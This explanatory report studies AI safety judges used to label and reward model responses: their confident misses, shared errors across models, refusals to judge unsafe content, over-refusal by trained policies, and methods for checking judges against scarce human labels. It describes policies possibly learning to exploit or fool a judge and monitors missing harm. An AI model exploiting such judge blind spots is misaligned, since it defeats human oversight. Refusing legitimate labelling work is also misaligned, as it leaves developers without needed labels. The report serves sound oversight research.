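The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 in three runs on the Llama model, using Qwen3Guard to classify responses as harmful or not.

| Reward | Rate of harmful responses | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Yes or no, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
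| Yes or no, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With the probability reward, the share rose because the harm Jev could detect fell faster during training than the harm it missed. A developer who looked only at the share would conclude that the policy was learning to fool the judge, even though confident misses had fallen by almost two thirds. In the second yes-or-no run, the overall rate of harm fell by about a third, but confident misses nearly doubled.

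The protocol passes a run if the amount clearly falls, rejects it if the amount clearly rises, and leaves unclear cases to the human audit. The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward for harmful prompts, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The other four needed an audit, but the researchers audited only two.

#### Why the form of the reward matters

The yes-or-no reward doesn't capture small differences between a refusal and a harmful answer that the judge passes. Those differences matter because the training method compares rewards across responses to the same prompt. It generates eight responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines whether training makes that response more or less likely.

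Suppose seven of the eight are refusals that Jev rates 2% likely to be harmful, and the eighth is a harmful answer rated 5%. The gate would pass all eight. With the yes-or-no reward, each scores 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With the probability reward, the refusals score 0.98 and the harmful answer 0.95. After the adjustment, each refusal has a value of about +0.4 and the harmful answer about −2.6. Training therefore pushes the policy away from the harmful answer, even though the judge had confidently rated it safe.

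This works only if the judge rates the harmful answer at least slightly worse than the refusals. In the Llama runs it often could not work, because all eight rewards were identical for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward and for 70% to 75% with the probability reward.

The probability reward made the policy less helpful, because short, cautious answers easily score well. On ordinary requests, another model rated the trained Llama policy's answers above the original's only 23% and 34% of the time in the two main runs. Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts raised these figures to 59% and 53%, while the attack success rate on HarmBench remained low, at 3.3% or less.

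With the yes-or-no reward, confident misses increased mainly on medical and mental-health questions, by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with little more than 1 point on the rest. This pattern is tentative because the researchers made the split after seeing the results, and the second checking model showed no clear increase on health prompts. It is consistent with *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), which found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Bad advice can be calm, polite and well organised, which leaves a judge few surface cues.

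#### What the human audit found

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Ten of the responses were confident misses according to the final human label. The researchers then gave the same responses to other judges. GPT-4o Mini, the second judge in the experiments, caught none of the ten. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

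This result is striking, but it rests on only ten responses. If a judge catches one in ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere up to about 45%. All ten responses also came from a single 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a single judge.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the 29 responses where they gave opposite labels, the final label followed one annotator chosen in advance. None of the ten confident misses had a harmful label from both annotators, so another pair might have agreed with the frontier judges on several of them.

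The other results also depend on the choice of standard. Among the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, the harmful share rises from 13.3% to 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator is enough. When a checking model decided which responses were confident misses, GPT-4o Mini caught between 23% and 65% of them, depending on the run. The audit is reasonable evidence that a stronger model does not automatically correct a weaker judge's confident mistakes, but it is weak evidence about how often frontier judges miss harm that people would agree on.

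### Mistakes that models share

A second judge helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. On the labelled responses that Lee, Moon and colleagues used before training, the classifier Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's mistakes had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three of those 30.

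*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar overlap in the grading of essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The study compared Jev with three general-purpose language models. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to another judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the uncertainty threshold.

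Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. The models rated most of the work lower than people did, so they may have shared a stricter standard instead of a blind spot. The effect for a developer is the same, because adding a second model with the same standard will not bring the labels closer to what people want.

#### Counting independent votes

Developers sometimes use a jury, in which several judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a vote contains. The formula is

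effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, φ is 0 and all k votes count. If every judge makes the same mistakes, φ is 1 and the jury is worth one vote.

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

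The jury of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, and better voting rules closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

People also disagree about many of these sentences, so the test may overstate how closely judges' mistakes match on clearer material. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a task closer to safety labelling, in which the models chose between two responses.

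Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with juries because they took the members' biases into account. Their most robust jury combined Llama 3 70B, which favoured the first response, with Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured the second, because opposite biases about order can cancel out in a vote. The third member, Command R Plus, barely reacted to apologies, but the jury was still sensitive to them because the other two favoured apologies and could outvote it. The jury agreed with people 70% of the time, slightly less than Llama 3 70B alone. A developer building a jury therefore needs to know how each member fails, and can't assume that models from different companies will correct each other's errors.

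#### Judges and policies from the same family

A judge can also overrate a policy model that shares its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

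Lee and colleagues at Google used PaLM 2 models as both judge and policy. If both models treat a dangerous mixture of medicines as harmless, the judge will approve the policy's advice to take it, and the label will look the same as a correct one.

Rao and Callison-Burch note that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even across providers, so choosing a judge from another company may help less than expected. Upgrading both judges can therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to detect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that checks for disagreement or contradiction miss errors that models share and apply consistently, because such errors produce neither.

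### The judge's own safety training

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models may also refuse to judge a dangerous response because the two kinds of request can look alike. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, encountered this problem while building a safety dataset in English and ten African languages. They had models write the unsafe prompts to limit their data collectors' exposure, and tried three models as judges of other models' responses. The table shows the percentage of judgments that failed or that the provider blocked, after up to three retries.

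| Judge | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The failures were far more common on unsafe prompts, so ordinary technical faults cannot explain most of them. The figures don't separate cases where the model declines to answer from cases where a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, but the developer gets no label in either case. So many of Claude Fable 5's judgments failed that the researchers stopped testing it early, and its percentages therefore come from fewer prompts.

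Missing verdicts are easy to overlook. Menezes and colleagues used a Claude model to score responses in Brazilian Portuguese, including six safety items. The judge refused to score two of the six for every model they tested, whatever the response said, and their software averaged the remaining four. The researchers then found the same gap in all eight of their previous sets of results. They now print the number of items in each average and recommend that anyone using a judge on sensitive material report its refusals.

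When a judge refuses to label some of the training data, the developer loses the examples it most needs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are severe, and the judge refuses 60% of the severe pairs and 2% of the others. That leaves 40 severe pairs among 922 labels, so their share falls from 10% to 4.3%. The 60 severe pairs missing from the reward model's training data probably include the worst ones.

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge that does the task. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed to do it, which shows that a frontier model can. The developer still has to check the judge's accuracy, since a model that always answers may answer wrongly. A company that can train its own judge could also follow OpenAI's approach and use one trained to be helpful but not to refuse.

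#### When training overrides the instructions

A judge may apply its developer's idea of harm instead of the definition it is given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, most of the 13 judges did this when given altered definitions of safety, such as one that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed about 5% on average. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy under the standard policy, which suggests that they had hardly been using it.

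When the researchers then kept the content of the rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the judges became more than twice as responsive to the altered definitions. The judges must therefore have understood the rules reasonably well, and the original labels seem to have led them to apply the standard they learned in training instead.

The same judges responded more to new facts than to new rules. When the prompt explained slang or events too recent for their training data, their average score on a test of 194 such prompts rose by about 10%. Developers can therefore fill some gaps in a judge's knowledge by adding explanations to the prompt. Neutral category names may change a judge's standard more effectively than a longer definition. According to the research, a judge that adapts more easily is also easier to mislead with incorrect information.

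#### False alarms

A judge trained to be cautious may also mark harmless text as harmful. One cause is that it confuses using harmful words with mentioning them. A journalist who quotes a racist slogan, or a person who repeats a false claim to rebut it, mentions the words without endorsing them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that systems that miss this distinction flag people who answer hate speech and misinformation, and finds that teaching them the distinction reduces these errors. Informal writing makes the distinction harder to detect because people often leave out quotation marks.

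Jev made no confident false alarms on the labelled test, but the judges behind it raised some on the uncertain cases. In the human audit, the annotators had labelled 31 of the uncertain responses harmless and nine harmful. GPT-4o Mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. GPT-5.6-sol caught eight of the harmful responses and flagged eight of the harmless ones. A stronger judge therefore helped considerably with cases that Jev had recognised as difficult, although it did poorly on confident misses. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on eight of the 200 responses in the audit.

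False alarms affect the trained policy because each one penalises a reasonable answer. When Lee, Moon and colleagues sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o Mini during training, the Llama policy did not become clearly safer on HarmBench. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it refused 50% and 39% in two runs, compared with 26% and 16% when Jev judged alone. Menezes and colleagues cite work by Pasch which found that language-model judges rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people do, so a policy that refuses too often might go unnoticed.

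## How judges have been checked against human labels

To find out how often a judge is wrong, researchers have people label a sample of the responses it judged, then compare the two sets of labels. The comparison treats the human labels as correct, although people make mistakes too. Researchers often sum up the result as one percentage, and a judge can score well on it while marking a large share of the harmful responses as safe.

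### Agreement, missed harm and kappa

In an invented example, people read 1,000 responses and find 50 of them harmful. The judge flags 25 of those 50 and nothing else.

| | People say harmful | People say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Judge passes | 25 | 950 | 975 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people give the same label to 975 of the 1,000 responses, so raw agreement is 97.5%. The judge passes 25 of the 50 harmful responses, so its missed-harm rate is 50%. It flags none of the 950 harmless responses, so its false-alarm rate is 0%.

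Raw agreement is high because most of the responses are harmless. A judge that never flagged anything would score 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

People call 5% of the responses harmful, and the judge flags 2.5%. If each chose responses at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.025 + 0.95 × 0.975 = 0.9275 of them. They actually agree on 0.975, so kappa is (0.975 − 0.9275) / (1 − 0.9275) = 0.66. A judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

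By a common convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, so a judge that misses half the harmful responses could still earn that label. Kappa also counts misses and false alarms equally. A second judge that caught all 50 harmful responses but wrongly flagged 47 harmless ones would also have a kappa of 0.66, with a lower raw agreement of 95.3%. A developer worried about severe harm would much prefer the second judge.

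In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. A combination of three automated evaluators agreed with the red-teamers on 89.0% of the attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Kappa can also be low when a judge does well. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and human annotators usually agreed about whether a response was relevant to the question, but kappa was only 0.63 because almost every response was relevant.

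### Checks from 2023 and 2024

The early checks tested models that developers have since replaced. Their scores are now history, but researchers still use their methods.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes checking GPT-4's labels against those of the experts who write the policy. The experts labelled a small "golden set" of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' labels. The experts then studied the disagreements, clarified the policy where it was ambiguous, and ran GPT-4 again.

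OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with two groups of human moderators. McKay's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* reports that GPT-4 labelled about as well as lightly trained moderators, and that experienced moderators did better than both. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* adds that the experienced moderators did better in every area, though often by a small margin. The golden set of expert-labelled examples is a poor final test, because experts who keep rewording a policy until GPT-4 matches their labels may be fitting the wording to those examples.

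Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many automatic judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Five paid labellers scored 1,361 responses from 1 to 5 for how fully they carried out a forbidden request. The researchers took the median and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. A simple search for refusal phrases, which counts every other response as a success, gave scores 0.48 higher than people did on average. The team's own judge, GPT-4o mini with written criteria, was only 0.01 too high. It calculates

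score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing.

This judge was much less accurate when there was some harm to measure. Its average error was 0.077 over all responses, but 0.196 over those that people had scored above zero. Souly and colleagues also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so the check provides little evidence of how accurately the judge scores answers that involve specialised or closely guarded knowledge.

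*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) collected many more labels. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, half of them to reworded, translated or encoded versions of the instruction. Six members of the team labelled all 7,040 responses. They counted a response as fulfilling the request if it gave substantial help, even after an apology, and 30.4% of the responses did. The researchers used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and tested every judge on the other 4,400. The table gives each judge's kappa.

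| Model | Prompted | Told to reason first | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.749 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.396 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.715 | 0.321 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.390 | −0.508 | 0.808 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.810 |

The largest models did best among the prompted judges, but size hardly mattered after training. Llama 3 8B had a negative score because its safety training often made it decline to give a verdict, which Xie and colleagues counted as a disagreement.

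The trained judges had an advantage in this test because they had seen six labelled responses to each of the 440 instructions and had learned the standard of the same six people who labelled the test. A judge can do much worse on someone else's labels. The main classifier from *HarmBench* (2024) agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time in its own test, but had a kappa of only 0.525 in this one. Comparing an agreement rate with a kappa exaggerates the drop, but some of it probably comes from different definitions of success.

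*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared models with a varied group of 112 crowdworkers, who had each rated the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot for an existing dataset. The researchers measured how well each rater's verdicts correlated with the share of the whole group that called a conversation unsafe, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-4 scored 0.59, higher than the median crowdworker (0.51) but lower than the averaged ratings of three crowdworkers chosen at random (0.72).

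GPT-4's disagreements with the group followed a pattern. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a sensitive subject, such as medicine or law. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe, and in 15 of those the chatbot had made a biased statement or had not condemned a hateful one. Movva and colleagues see these disagreements as differences in values. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels would learn these differences because they are consistent.

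### Checks from 2026

Recent checks cover more languages and newer judges, although several still rely on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's verdicts. The kappa between Claude and this person on whether a response gave usable harmful help was 0.86 overall, 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. Zhou and colleagues call this stable across languages, but 55 responses each for Chinese and mixed text are too few to rule out a real weakness there.

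GPT-4o also judged 250 of the responses and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. One judge flagged 21 responses and the other 19, but only 14 were the same, so they disagreed about 12 of the 26 responses that at least one of them flagged.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared the majority vote of three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B) with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each of eight languages. Agreement averaged about 94%. The questions came from a dataset of indirect or ethically ambiguous requests about technology.

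*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used GPT-4o to score responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as harmful. One native speaker for each of English, Chinese and Hindi scored 400 responses, and gave the same score as GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of them, respectively. For Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge instead of people. The two models agreed on whether a response was harmful in 72.7% to 86.4% of cases, and Gemini flagged less harm than GPT-4o in all four languages.

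It is unclear whether GPT-4o or Gemini was closer to the truth. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o on 152 samples and found it stricter than people about what counts as unsafe, which suggests Gemini was closer. But when Nawal and colleagues translated a sample of Igbo responses into English, the share that GPT-4o called harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%, so it may have been missing harm in the original language. People who can read Igbo would need to check the responses to settle the question.

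Agreement between two judges measures only consistency. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), two large general-purpose models had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, while the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 had 0.24 with one and 0.28 with the other. In a majority vote among the three, the two large models would outvote Llama Guard 3 whenever they agreed, even if they were wrong.

In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 responses in English and South Asian languages, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised the kappa to 0.67. The paper takes this as a sign that many disagreements were borderline, but the increase is small, so many others probably were not.

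The judging procedure can matter as much as the model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu 2026, not the Mu who worked on OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards) compared six methods of judging jailbreaks. Five of them used the same Qwen model, in a version without safety training so that it would not refuse. One test set contained 330 responses, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

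JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, matched the human labels on 85.5% of these responses. Its other scores imply that it flagged 85 responses as successful, including 30 that people had called unsuccessful, and missed 18 successful ones. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, wrongly flagged 10 and missed 6. This result supports Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's proposal to ask judges narrower questions. JADES also did best on a second set of 400 responses, but its developers built that set, so it may share the method's assumptions about what counts as a success.

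### How reliable the human labels are

In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024), Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to measure how often their models gave harmless answers. To check Llama Guard's judgments, they paid three annotators to label each of 200 responses. All three gave the same label on only 46% of the responses, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen between two labels at random.

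One of the researchers then relabelled the 134 responses on which the annotators and Llama Guard 3 had not all agreed. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 94% against the revised labels. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, and 100% is perfect.

When revising the labels, the researcher must have sided with Llama Guard 3 against all three annotators at least a dozen times. The annotators were unanimous on about 92 responses, but Llama Guard 3 matched them on only 66, so it contradicted them about 26 times. Its F1 score of 94% against the revised labels allows only about 12 errors in the whole sample. The researcher may have been right each time, but the 94% depends heavily on one person's judgment.

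The reference labels in *AICompanionBench* (2026) depend partly on the answers of six language models. One annotator sorted conversations with AI companions into eight unsafe categories and a safe one, and the models did the same. Kappa between the annotator and the models was 0.59. The annotator then finalized the labels after reviewing the models' answers and making revisions. A judge similar to those models will probably score better against the final labels than against the original ones.

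A judge's rate of agreement with people is easier to interpret when compared with how often people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behaviour, had six annotators label 30 responses each. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). The judge was close to the human level on this task, though a sample this small could hide a modest difference.

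The same comparison makes the misses in *AI Security Leaderboard* look more serious. The evaluators missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, and human inconsistency probably doesn't explain this, because two people independently labelled a fifth of that sample with a kappa of 0.80. But the labellers were not subject experts, and both could have made the same mistake about a technical answer.

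### Choices in the design of a check

#### Majority vote or experts

Averaging over many people removes much of the noise in individual labels. On the 350 conversations that Movva and colleagues used, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.16 among the crowdworkers. Alpha works like kappa but for any number of raters, so their agreement was little better than chance. When Movva and colleagues split the 112 crowdworkers into two random halves, however, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.95.

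Some of the disagreement between individual raters may come from how the dataset combines each rater's answers. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Two raters who agreed on 15 of the 16 answers could therefore reach opposite verdicts.

A stable average of crowd ratings measures the crowd's opinion, which may differ from that of specialists. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares more than 100 crowd raters with trust-and-safety experts on 350 conversations, and finds that the disagreements depend on the structure and content of the dialogue and on the raters' reasons. The crowd's opinion may be the better standard for judging insults, but one chemist's judgment should count for more than that of a hundred untrained people on whether a chemical procedure would work. Experts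 also disagree among themselves, however.

#### Pairs or single responses

Most of these checks test judges on whether a single response is harmful, but a safety preference label compares two responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that their judges' agreement with people on pairs was well below what other studies report for single responses. A judge can recognise that both responses are harmful and still rank them in the wrong order. A developer who needs preference labels should therefore test the judge on pairs.

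Agreement also varied by subject. Every judge agreed with the human labels on fewer than 60% of the self-harm comparisons. All of them did best on CSAM, the most severe category, perhaps because the rules about it leave less room for opinion. Even there, the top judge agreed with the human labels on only 78% of comparisons.

#### Random or stratified samples

A random sample shows how a judge performs on the mix of responses it will be used on, but it may contain few harmful ones. If 5% of responses are harmful, a sample of 200 contains about 10. A judge that caught all 10 could still miss up to about 26% of harmful responses overall, at the 95% confidence level. If the sample had 50 harmful responses and the judge caught them all, that limit would fall to about 6%.

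Researchers therefore often use stratified samples, in which they take a chosen number of responses from each group. This changes raw agreement and kappa. The judge from the first example misses half the harm and raises no false alarms. On a sample of 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, its raw agreement would be 75% instead of 97.5%, and its kappa would be 0.50 instead of 0.66. Its missed-harm rate would still be 50%.

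It also matters whose labels define the groups. Upadhyaya and Sikdar probably grouped responses by the judges' labels, since people had not yet read them. When a Gemma model answered in Arabic, the judges labeled 4.7% of its responses harmful. Suppose that 6% of the judges' labels were wrong in both groups. Of 1,000 responses, the judges would flag 47, and 44 of those would be harmful. They would pass the other 953, but 57 of those would also be harmful. The judges would therefore miss 57 of the 101 harmful responses, or 56%, despite matching human labels 94% of the time. The real errors may have been distributed differently, but 94% agreement doesn't rule out a miss rate this high.

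The table brings the main checks together.

| Check | Sample | Human labels | Judge | Result | Severity of the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content covered by a written policy | Lightly trained and experienced moderators | GPT-4 | Level with the first group, below the second | Ordinary platform moderation |
| Souly and colleagues | 1,361 responses | Median of five paid labellers | GPT-4o mini with criteria | Average error 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Answers a person could find online within an hour |
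| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 responses | Six team members | GPT-4o; trained Mistral 7B | κ = 0.79; κ = 0.81 | 44 topics, from legal advice to crimes against children |
| Movva and colleagues | 350 conversations | 112 crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Correlation 0.59 (median person 0.51) | Conversations on sensitive topics |
| Nakshatri and colleagues | 200 responses | Three paid annotators, then one researcher | Llama Guard 3 | F1 of 94% | Requests for harmful help in everyday chats |
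| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs | Trained annotators, with specialists for CSAM | 11 judges | 62% to 71% agreement | Half concerned CSAM |
| Zhou and colleagues | 185 responses | One person | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | κ = 0.86 | Violence, fraud and cyberattacks |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | 200 responses in each of eight languages | Human annotation | Vote of three open models | About 94% agreement | Indirect or ambiguous technology questions |
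| Nawal and colleagues | 400 responses in each of three languages | One native speaker per language | GPT-4o | Same score on 78% to 85% | Harmful requests, answered with the help of a web page |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 responses | 18 bilingual annotators | GPT-4o | κ = 0.64 | A range of harm categories |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 jailbreak attempts | Red-teamers without subject expertise | Three evaluators combined | 89.0% agreement, 23.6% of harm missed | Harmful requests that non-experts could assess |
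| Mu | 400 and 330 responses | Labels from two earlier datasets | JADES with a Qwen model | 92.3% and 95.2% agreement | Harmful requests used in public jailbreak tests |

Few of these checks involve material that only a handful of people are allowed to read. The clearest exception is the half of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's check that covers CSAM.

### Measuring harm and supplying labels

A developer can use a judge to measure how often a policy gives harmful responses, or to supply labels for training the policy. A judge may be good enough for measurement but not for training.

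For measurement, a developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − missed-harm rate − false-alarm rate).

The judge in the first example flags 2.5% of responses, misses half the harm and raises no false alarms. The formula gives 0.025 / 0.5 = 5%, which is the true rate of harmful responses. In training, knowing that the judge misses half the harm doesn't identify which 25 of the 975 passed responses are harmful, so the policy is still rewarded for those 25.

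Comparisons between models or settings can also be valid despite a judge's errors. When Nawal and colleagues required models to answer in the language of a web page instead of English, the rate of harmful responses rose under both judges, from 50.3% to 57.4% according to GPT-4o and from 48.7% to 54.1% according to GPT-5.5. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), some pairs of safety judges had a kappa of only 0.47 or 0.48, but the trends were generally consistent when the researchers averaged over many responses.

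Both the correction and the comparison assume that the judge's error rates stay roughly the same, but training a policy against the judge can change them. In one run with the Jev judge, the share of harmful responses that the judge confidently passed nearly tripled. A developer who used the earlier share to correct the later measurements would make the trained policy look safer than it was.

A reward model's accuracy on stored examples may not show how well it will work in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model scores only the current policy's responses during training, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted how well reward models picked the best of several finished responses, but in RLHF the outcome also depended on whether the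 reward model and the policy came from the same line of models.

If a judge labels every response to a request "harmful", the policy learns nothing from those responses even when the labels are correct, because training depends on differences in reward. The same problem can occur with Jev's yes-or-no reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures both a judge's accuracy and how often it gives every response in a group the same reward, then tests the policies trained with that judge.

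Some researchers train on a judge's scores before anyone has compared the judge with people. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) did this and acknowledges that the judge's reliability is not settled. The reward rose during training, including on held-out questions, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely memorised the training questions. But the same judge scored both sets, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge could have produced the same rise. Human labels on the trained policy's responses could show whether the responses had improved or the policy had exploited the judge.

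## Checking a judge when human labels are scarce, forbidden or disputed

Most checks of AI judges use text that ordinary annotators can read. A developer who then relies on the same judge for severe material infers that its verdicts there are good too, because it agrees with people on the text they can read and severe material is similar in the ways that matter. Human labels can support the claim about agreement, but the claim about similarity is harder to test because a direct test needs labels for severe material, which the developer lacks.

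### Whether severe material is similar enough

How safe the inference is depends on why people can't read the material. An account of torture is more distressing than an account of a pub fight but no harder to understand, so a judge that can rank two responses about the fight can probably rank two about torture. Illegal material need not be harder to judge either. The judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested agreed with human labels more often on CSAM than on any other subject.

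No number of correct verdicts about household cleaners would show that a judge can assess more dangerous knowledge. It may know which cleaners are unsafe to mix and still be unable to tell a working method for making a nerve agent from a broken one.

A judge can also behave differently on severe material for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, Claude Fable 5 failed to return most of its verdicts on unsafe prompts, but only a few of its verdicts on safe English prompts were missing. A developer who had tested it only on those safe prompts would have seen little sign of the problem.

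A graded test would give better evidence of similarity than a single agreement rate. The developer could sort cases within one subject by the expertise they require, from school chemistry to postgraduate chemistry, and have qualified people label each level. If the judge missed 4%, 5% and 5% of the harm at three successive levels, the developer could reasonably expect a similar miss rate at the next level. If it missed 4%, 9% and 20%, the developer should expect a higher rate. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparison doesn't show which pattern is more likely, because it was between subjects, not between levels of difficulty within one subject.

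A trend that is flat across milder cases may not hold for more severe ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot responses to invented users with mental health problems. Their ratings differed from one another by an average of 0.512 points on a five-point scale for mild cases, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.552 for severe ones. The mild and moderate results gave no reason to expect more disagreement on the severe cases. The changes between severity levels are small and concern human raters, but a judge's error rate could change direction in the same way.

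### Cases that authorised experts can check

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, to check a classifier on nuclear weapons, a subject where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported the result.

NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic was allowed to see. Anthropic built a classifier from the list, ran it on generated test prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic used the agency's comments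 to improve the classifier, then repeated the process.

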